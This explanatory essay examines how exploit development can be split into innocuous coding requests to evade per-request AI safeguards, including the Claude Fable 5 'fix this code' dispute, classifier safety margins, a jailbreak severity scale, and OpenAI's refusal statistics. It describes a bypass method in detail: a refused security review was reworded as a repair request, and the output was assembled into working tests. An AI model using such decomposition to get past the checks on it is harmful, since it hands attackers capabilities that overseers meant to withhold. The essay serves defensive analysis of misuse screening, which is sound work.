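# Splitting exploit development into ordinary coding requests, and the limits of screening AI requests one at a time

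## How exploits are made and how AI requests are screened

Exploit development means turning a software flaw into code that takes advantage of it, for instance to read someone else's files or take over their machine. This used to require a specialist, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do a good part of it. Companies that sell these models, including Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes GPT), want to keep that ability from attackers while still giving most of it to the programmers and security staff who fix flaws. Much of the protection consists of filters that judge each request as it comes in. An attacker can try to get around them by asking for a series of small pieces of programming help, such as an explanation of a crash or a repair to a function, without ever asking for an exploit. Security researchers, AI developers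 and governments disagree about how far this defeats the filters.

### From a crash to an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term more broadly, to include weak security procedures and internal controls. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A misplaced button, for example, annoys users but does not give anyone a way to misuse the software.

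Exploit development often starts when someone feeds a program an odd input and it crashes. A programmer then looks for the cause, which might be a line of code that writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. After finding the cause, the programmer can build a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the vulnerability is real, such as a small file that makes the program crash every time. Defenders use it to confirm the bug and later to check the fix, but it also gives attackers a starting point.

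The next step is to judge how serious the bug is, which is harder than it sounds. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on a model it judged too dangerous for general release at the time, describes a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. The bug crashes the program, but Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do anything worse with it. The report also describes a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. Someone reading only the source code might have concluded that a standard protection ruled out an attack, and only attempting the exploit showed that the protection did not apply there. Defenders therefore sometimes write exploits too, to learn how serious a bug is.

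Once a vulnerability is found, the software's maintainer writes a patch, and an attacker writes an exploit, which is code or input that uses the vulnerability to gain an effect such as access or control. A published patch also helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the patch a roadmap to the bug and attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to the "patch gap", the period when the fix is public but many machines still lack it.

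*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a test that divides the path from a proof of concept to a working exploit into 16 capabilities, each of which a program checks automatically. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It must trigger the bug and then progress to running arbitrary code inside the engine's process. Every model tested could trigger the bugs. Claude Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of 41 bugs. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one succeeded on two bugs with its own proprietary tooling. In spring 2026, many models could therefore produce a proof of concept, but few could write an exploit against a well-defended target. Stronger models have followed. OpenAI's *GPT-6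 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without anyone guiding each step.

An exploit is only a piece of code. In an intrusion, someone uses an exploit, or something simpler like a stolen password, to get into a real organisation's systems. The intruder usually has to gain higher privileges on the first machine, move to others, keep their access, and then steal or damage something.

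### Why a model that can debug can also find flaws

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unsupervised, and say the same improvements made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

Their test procedure makes the claim plausible, at least for finding flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave the model a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability, and let it work. Typically the model read the code, guessed where something might go wrong, ran the program to check the guess, added debugging output when it needed more information, and repeated the process. It finished with either a bug report and a proof of concept or a statement that it had found nothing. Without the word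 "vulnerability" in the instruction, this would be ordinary debugging, because both jobs consist mainly of comparing what code is supposed to do with what it does. That comparison also finds flaws that never cause a crash, such as a login page that lets people in without a password.

AI models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities has not improved at the same rate as their ability to find them, however. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in 2026, was good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. It produced working exploits from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the experiment was rerun. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) offers another explanation for the increase, suspecting that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning, which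 rewards a model for successful attempts.

Beren's view is an outsider's guess, and it contradicts a flat statement by people who worked on the model. The disagreement matters because, if Beren is right, a developer could perhaps sell an excellent coding model and leave out the training that makes it excellent at exploits. On Carlini and colleagues' account, any good enough coding model will also be good at exploits, whether or not its developer wants that. Finding flaws is so similar to debugging that a clean separation of those two skills looks unlikely on either account.

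### The layers of safeguard

Developers cannot easily remove the skill from the model, so they put controls around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach "defense in depth", meaning that an attacker should have to get past several controls because no single one is reliable. Claude Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's strongest model with heavy safeguards for general use. Anthropic released it in June 2026, then suspended it for almost three weeks after a US export-control order. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. The controls differ a good deal in how much information is available to each.

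Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, so the model that would do the work also screens the request. It can use the whole current conversation, including any files and program output, but nothing from earlier conversations or the same person's other accounts unless the developer supplies it. OpenAI supplies something of this kind by applying a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. This boundary rules out most dual-use security help, meaning help that serves both attack and defence.

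A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those it judges harmful. It works during the conversation, and because it is separate from the main model, a prompt that fools one may not fool the other. In a later post on Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic sorts security work into four groups:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant. The classifiers should block all of it.
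- High-risk dual use, which includes exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find its weak points). Anthropic blocks this too, for now.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Many of these requests get through and a large fraction do not.
- Benign use, including debugging, secure coding and the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not aim to block these, though some fall inside a safety margin of probably harmless requests that the classifiers stop on purpose.

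Exploit development and the repair of a known flaw therefore fall into different categories, even though both can start from the same crash. Anthropic also says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier given only the text of a request cannot check either.

A developer also can't simply make the classifier more sensitive. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a company can tolerate blocking only a small fraction of its harmless traffic, so the useful measure is how many attacks a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. Suppose that 100 requests in a million come from attackers, and that a classifier catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 99% of its roughly 10,100 flags would be on harmless requests.

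When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request can go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the launch on the education site DeepLearning.AI, adds that a customer can choose an outright refusal instead. Fallback adds no information about the user, but it makes a mistaken flag somewhat less harmful because a wrongly flagged programmer still gets an answer. A correctly flagged attacker also gets whatever Opus 4.8 is able and willing to give. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any fallback. That figure covers sessions of every kind, so it gives little idea of how often people doing security work are flagged.

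Reviewing logs later covers more activity than the other screening methods, but the model has usually answered by then. Automated systems, and in some arrangements people, search stored requests for patterns across conversations or accounts. This requires logs, which many businesses do not want an AI company to keep. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a compromise Anthropic offers, in which the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud and Anthropic's automated systems scan them there for patterns across requests, but no Anthropic employee can read them. Before that, customers whose contracts forbade any storage had only request-by-request screening. The same article mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) delegated attack tasks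 to others and kept stolen passwords and similar data from one session to the next. Screening requests one at a time is poorly suited to detecting an operation spread across agents and sessions in this way.

Access controls restrict AI capabilities according to who the customer is. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar arrangement, in which a group of testers gets the most advanced security functions first. Vetting establishes whether a person has a legitimate reason to make a request, which the request's text cannot show. It does not reveal what a vetted person does afterwards, or whether someone has stolen the account.

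Refusal training and classifiers are usually forms of request screening, which uses only the current request or conversation to determine whether the AI should answer. Cross-request monitoring assesses requests together, across a conversation, an account or several accounts. This distinction holds for most traffic, but it is starting to become less clear because OpenAI now gives its monitors more context for high-risk users.

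### Splitting, and three things it resembles

Splitting, which researchers call decomposition, means dividing a task that a model would refuse into requests, or fragments, that it would answer, then combining the answers. A fragment need not contain a lie or a trick. A person who asks for an explanation of a crash does want one, and a classifier that allows the question has classified its text correctly. The harm lies in the overall plan, which no single request contains. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes this case, in which a user spreads individually permissible steps over sessions, accounts and products.

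People often use "jailbreak" for many things, including splitting exploit development into ordinary coding requests. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. In the simplest case, a user disguises a forbidden request in a single message and the model answers it in full. Better screening can in principle catch this, because the text contains the whole harmful request and the whole answer.

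A user may also ask openly for an exploit and falsely claim that the target's owner has hired them to write it. The only lie is about their authorisation. The remedy is to verify their identity and permission, which cannot be done by reading the request more closely.

The technique most similar to splitting is gradual escalation, in which the user begins with a mild request and pushes a little further with each turn. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that adjust to the model's replies, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt. When escalation works, the model gives an answer it should have refused and all the evidence is in one conversation, whereas splitting may involve no such answer and may leave the evidence in several places. These categories can overlap in practice. Someone can put all the fragments into one conversation, though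 a model that considers the whole conversation then has a fair chance of noticing. They can also use a false story to explain a fragment that might raise suspicion.

Two papers showed that the problem is real. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could extract more hazardous knowledge from a guarded model's permissible answers than through a conventional jailbreak. They also argued mathematically that any defence which limits this leakage makes the model less useful to honest people. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024; presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025) combined a strong model that refuses harmful work with a weak model that does not. Together, the models wrote deliberately vulnerable code in 43% of trials, while neither succeeded in much more than 3% alone.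 These results come from multiple-choice questions and from short programs written by models of the Claude 3 and Llama 2 generation. Planting a flaw in a script is much easier than breaking into a hardened browser, so neither paper establishes what splitting can achieve for exploit development.

### The argument against relying on request screening

The case that splitting defeats request screening has five premises.

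1. The work of developing an exploit divides into fragments.
2. Each fragment matches requests that legitimate programmers and defenders make.
3. The attacker can divide the work and reassemble the answers.
4. The result gives the attacker uplift, meaning ability beyond what the tools and models already available would provide.
5. Blocking the fragments would cost legitimate users too much.

Therefore request screening alone cannot contain the capability.

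The argument depends on all five, because if even one indispensable stage of the work looks unlike anything an ordinary programmer would ask for, a filter can concentrate on that stage and ignore the rest. Also, someone who knows enough to split an exploit into harmless-looking parts and combine the answers may not need much help, while a beginner, who would gain the most, may be unable to split it. In some of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the weak model generated the fragments itself, which suggests that attackers could get around this problem, but whether that works for hard exploits would have to be tested.

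Uplift also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would rate as serious. Today the same bypass would rate as no uplift, because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, splitting a request gives an attacker very little if a freely available model would have answered it anyway.

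The burden on legitimate users is partly a question of fact and partly one of values. A bank and a hobbyist programmer will not agree on how many blocked debugging requests one prevented attack is worth. The conclusion is also narrower than people on either side sometimes make it, because it is only about whether screening "alone" can "contain" the problem. The premises are all compatible with a filter that slows attackers down or forces them to rely more on their own skill.

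## The "fix this code" dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models. The apparent trigger was a report that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to do work it had refused, mainly by asking it to fix code rather than review it for security problems. The parties disagreed about whether the safeguards had failed or the model had worked as intended.

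### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and patch flaws in their own software. Everyone else got Fable 5, so the case for a general release depended heavily on its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

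Amazon's researchers found something narrower within days. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a White House call about another subject, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

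According to an Anthropic source, the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down at about 1 p.m. on Friday. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. US export rules count access by a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

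More than two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July with a new classifier.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Their paper is unpublished. Most public information about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. Willison (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic in which she says that Anthropic is not paying her. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. But Anthropic chose her to review the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

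Moussouris describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". According to Moussouris, all they did after that was turn the output into scripts that test the patches, which took several manual steps.

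Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* why this could still be a concern. The model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in other people's code.

On 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws, and the results as a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Moussouris mentions only the test scripts, not an exploit. They may be describing the same thing, because a test that confirms a repair often triggers the flaw in the old version and shows that it no longer triggers in the new one, which makes the script close to a proof of concept. Neither has confirmed this.

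Both accounts conflict with one from the government's side. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, citing administration officials, reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. That would be a far more serious failure than the one Moussouris read about. Outsiders cannot check this claim without the paper or the other companies' findings, but neither of the two parties known to have read the paper describes such a workaround.

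The case is only partly an example of splitting. The researchers mainly changed the wording of their request, giving the model the same code but asking for a repair instead of a review. The manual steps afterwards look more like splitting, because people built on the model's answers. How much skill those steps took is not public.

### Whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new

Anthropic's main defence was that anyone could get the same results from other models. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report and found that many less capable ones could identify them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The eight it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model several releases old.

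If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker no uplift on those flaws, and one of the five premises of the case against request screening fails here. But Anthropic ran the retest itself and had a strong interest in this result. Its announcement gives no prompts, number of attempts or success rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether Haiku 4.5 reproduced the demonstration every time or once in fifty tries.

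Security professionals broadly backed the claim. About 100 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their view that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could reproduce the findings. Their view carries some weight because many of them use such models every day. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so their letter is evidence about what AI models can generally do, not a check of the experiment.

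The signatories also went further than Anthropic did, writing that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. For exploit writing, at least, the ExploitBench results support Anthropic, because even the earlier Mythos Preview came out far ahead of the other models.

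The retest shows that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's test set, but not what Fable 5 would have found if asked to fix code with much harder flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but an experiment on known and planted vulnerabilities was unlikely to expose one. Known flaws often have public descriptions that a model may have seen in training, and planted ones may be easier to spot than flaws that have survived years of expert review. The experiment was therefore a poor test of what Fable 5 could do without the safeguard, though it was a reasonable test of whether the safeguard could be avoided.

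An administration official gave Axios a similar reason for leaving other companies alone, saying their models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, Haiku 4.5's ability to exploit an easy bug hardly matters, because the worry is what the stronger model could do once someone gets past its safeguards.

Anthropic replies that bypassing one safeguard in one place doesn't bypass the rest. Its classifiers also check the model's answers, and the company says the Amazon technique reached only into the safety margin. A request to build a chain of exploits would be a different matter. This is plausible, but a test of repair requests on hard, previously unknown flaws would be better evidence than either side's argument, and nobody appears to have published one.

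### What the government explained

iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. A Bloomberg story about the letter, carried by News Times (2026), notes that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

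Officials put more weight in public on how Anthropic had behaved. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak not serious and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down.

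The government may have had other motives. Albergotti's single source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If these reports are right, the government may have acted mainly for reasons other than the bypass, and the suspension is weak evidence that it judged this particular leak to be dangerous.

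In a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June, four members of Congress also asked Lutnick for the factual basis of his finding, the technical evaluations behind it, and whether other public models had the same capability. A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, faced similar questions at a House hearing. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

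CAISI does not seem to have commented publicly. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is fair, the department's own technical specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness supposedly justified the order. However, they may have formed that opinion only after 12 June, and strong safeguards could still be too weak for a model this capable.

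Amazon has disclosed even less. Its spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Kahn found it unclear why the company tested Fable 5's safeguards at all.

Not every outsider sided with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) describes people who take the company's warnings about its models seriously and thought releasing Fable 5 might have been reckless if the safeguards were not robust enough. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable could pose risks large enough to justify government intervention in other technologies. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether "fix this code" was the kind of jailbreak that would create such risks.

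Other developers can't learn from the settlement how much leakage through ordinary coding requests the government will accept. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on release plans, and disclose malicious activity involving the models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the terms are secret and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls.

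### The new classifier and its cost

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how much more often when it announced the change. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it gives little indication of how the classifier handles other ways of asking for a repair.

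Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's description of the drawbacks supports the second prediction. Both agreed that the government had overreacted, but Moussouris thinks a model that repairs code and tests the patch is working as intended, while Anthropic treats this as a borderline case that its safeguards may reasonably block.

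The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes the new block's benefit harder to see, because that model found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's retest. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment after 1 July might have got much the same help from the weaker model, provided it answered. For flaws of that difficulty, the block inconveniences programmers and barely slows an attacker. The block could be more useful for flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot, but the public accounts of the experiment don't cover those.

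The original safeguards blocked requests to review code for security issues but allowed requests to repair it. If a repair yields the same knowledge as a review, it is unclear what the classifier was protecting.

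## The case for screening requests as one layer of defence

Anthropic answers that the classifier is meant to stop attacks that only a model as strong as Fable 5 makes possible, which are more dangerous than repairs to easy flaws. It blocks some harmless work so that it misses less dangerous work. OpenAI takes a similar approach, and neither company claims to stop all misuse. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind. Both companies want misuse to take so much time and effort that few people manage it.

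### What an imperfect filter can do

On this view, a filter can be worth having even if it lets many fragments through, as long as it makes dangerous help that attackers couldn't get elsewhere slow and expensive to obtain and easy to detect. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but lets it find many of the others, on the grounds that defenders gain more from knowing about a flaw than attackers do. Splitting therefore defeats the safeguard's purpose only if it gives attackers help that only the newest model can provide.

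An attacker who splits the work also loses the model's ability to work alone, which is probably the best argument for screening. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, experts gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard tools, then supervised it without contributing any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit, though against a version that turned out to lack some of the public release's protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. An attacker with unscreened access to such a model might only have to write a prompt and wait two days. An attacker who splits the work can't give the model the overall goal, because the filter would catch it, so they have to decide what to ask, check each answer and put the pieces together.

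This matters less for experts. OpenAI notes that a human researcher still directs most AI-assisted vulnerability research, pointing the model at promising code and keeping it out of dead ends. An expert who splits an exploit into parts would work much as legitimate researchers already do.

Screening can also expose attackers whom it fails to stop. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers, the filter blocks such requests half the time, and the attacker repeats each request until it gets through. On average, this will leave ten blocked requests on the account for an investigator to examine. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and its own investigators identified them. So detection works on some attackers, although the number of bans doesn't show how many it missed.

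The same calculation gives a poor result for fragments. If the ten requests look like normal programming, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of such requests, the chance of at least one block is about 10%. Any programmer asking ten ordinary questions would face the same chance, so an investigator would learn nothing from a block.

Developers can also repair their safeguards. Anthropic is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report bypasses, and OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme day and night. An attacker who spends weeks on a bypass may lose it soon after someone else reports it. Repairs work best when a bypass depends on a particular trick that a new classifier can learn to recognise. Splitting exploit development into ordinary requests gives a classifier less to recognise, because it is a way of organising work.

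Some critics argue that filters must eventually fail. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter's response to Anthropic's proposals, describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every hostile prompt. The NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published the proof in June 2026. Outside testers have also found broad bypasses in some deployed models. But the proof doesn't establish how long a bypass takes to find, so developers can accept it and still argue for filters on the grounds that they make attacks slower and more expensive.

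### How the safety margin works

Anthropic explains its classifiers with a diagram that arranges requests from harmless to harmful. Clearly dangerous requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, are at the harmful end. Ambiguous requests, such as one to search for vulnerabilities, come next because they are clearly about security but could serve defence. The remaining requests are probably or certainly harmless, and include most ordinary programming.

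With a perfect classifier, Anthropic could put the blocking line exactly where requests become ambiguous. Real classifiers make mistakes, so a line there would let through some harmful requests that looked slightly safer than they were. Anthropic therefore moves the line further into the harmless side, and only requests that look very clearly safe get an answer. The distance between the two lines is the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

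The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a successful bypass. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may get it through the screen, but if the request came from the margin, the attacker has only gained something that was probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which reaches one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which is the most serious kind. On 30 June, Anthropic classed every Fable 5 bypass reported by then, including Amazon's, as minor.

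The reasoning is sound for disguised requests, but it assumes that a classifier can tell roughly how dangerous a request is from its text, which is doubtful for vulnerability finding. The same instruction to check a file might reveal a trivial mistake or a flaw that no other model could have found, and Anthropic wants to allow the first result and block the second. A classifier that reads the model's answer has more information, but it would still need to judge how hard the flaw would have been for other models to find.

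Splitting causes a different problem, because the attacker doesn't need to disguise a dangerous request. Their questions may already belong on the harmless side, some of them far from the blocking line. Anthropic could widen the margin to cover them, but it would then block the same questions from everyone else.

### Rating how serious a bypass is

Developers and governments need a way to tell harmless bypasses from harmful ones. They had not agreed on one in June, when the government forced Fable 5 offline. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each bypass on four axes.

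| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
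| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level. The levels run from informational (CJS-0) through low, medium and high to critical (CJS-4), each several times more serious than the one below. In two of Anthropic's examples, reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

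Assessors rate a bypass CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero, whatever it would have scored on the other axes. Otherwise, they can raise the level calculated from the sum but not lower it.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows why the first rule matters. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library. If a bypass had led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool did, the capability gain would have been high. A technique that worked only on that flaw would score zero for breadth, but assessors could still raise the final level because Anthropic allows this for new, hard-to-find critical flaws in widely deployed software. Today the same bypass would have a capability gain of zero and rate CJS-0, even though the model would have done the same thing in both cases.

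It makes sense to measure severity against what attackers already have. But if one company released a model that found difficult flaws for anyone who asked, comparable bypasses of every other company's models would be rated less severe, even though the world had become more dangerous. The scale also depends heavily on the comparison with other models. In the Fable 5 case, the main public comparison is Anthropic's own retest, and if that showed no capability gain, the scoring would end there.

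Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about companies maintaining the scale that others use to judge their models, and would prefer an independent standards body to run it. The newsletter's author helped found a competing scoring project, so he is not neutral either. His other criticism draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores did not account for whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed. He expects the companies' scale to have a similar gap, because a bypass matters far more when the model can act on live infrastructure than when it answers customers' questions. That gap may be less serious for exploit development, since the attacker can take the code and use it elsewhere.

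Splitting is harder to rate than a single clever prompt. The following rating is the author's analysis, not Anthropic's.

Splitting would get the highest score for discoverability. Researchers have been publishing on it since at least 2024, and anyone who has divided up a job could think of it. It would probably also score high on breadth, because it applies to almost any target. A strict assessor might, however, count each division as a separate, narrow technique, because each exploit has to be divided in its own way.

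Splitting an exploit into ordinary requests should score low for ease of weaponisation, since the attacker has to make many requests, test the answers and assemble them. Anthropic's definition is slightly unclear here, because it includes the effort of producing a working attack but also describes the axis as being about expertise in using language models, not expertise in security. Splitting an exploit takes much effort and security knowledge, but perhaps little skill at prompting. The score would rise if a weaker model could write the fragments, as one did in some of the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

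Capability gain would decide how splitting is rated. If the assembled answers only match what a freely available model would have produced, splitting rates CJS-0, however easy and well known it is. If they form an exploit that no other tool could have helped with, the gain might be large. Anthropic lowers the capability gain score when the attacker needs expert judgement to tell good output from bad, as someone splitting a hard exploit usually does. But it scores anything that greatly speeds up experts highly, which splitting might do.

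If splitting gives attackers a real gain, it would probably rate somewhere in the middle of the scale, with a good case for raising it. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include bypasses with no near-term remedy because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model, and splitting fits that description fairly well. Without a measurement of how much help splitting recovers on hard exploits, though, an assessor could defend almost any rating from CJS-0 upwards.

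### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published more numbers than Anthropic about how well its layers work. Astra is trained to refuse harmful requests. While it writes an answer, activation classifiers can monitor patterns in its internal computations. If those patterns suggest harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has judged it. A fast classifier also sorts messages by topic and sends those related to cybersecurity to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. For users outside the trusted access programme, the blocks also cover chained exploit development and large-scale vulnerability research. Offline detection can detect some of what the other layers miss.

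OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%), compared with 59.0% (53.9–64.1%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it means that the share of attacks that got unsafe help fell from 41% to 8.5%.

The comparison somewhat favours Astra because OpenAI had automated attackers write the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, which put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. OpenAI says the older models' scores do not represent their performance on real traffic. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise the attackers it was trained against.

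Both figures cover only the model's own refusals, with the production classifiers switched off. The full system should do better, but how much depends on whether the classifiers miss the same attacks as the model. If a classifier caught nine in ten of the attacks that Astra missed, fewer than 1% would get through. If it missed all the same attacks as Astra, the figure would stay at 8.5%. For biological risks, OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers so that their errors will overlap less.

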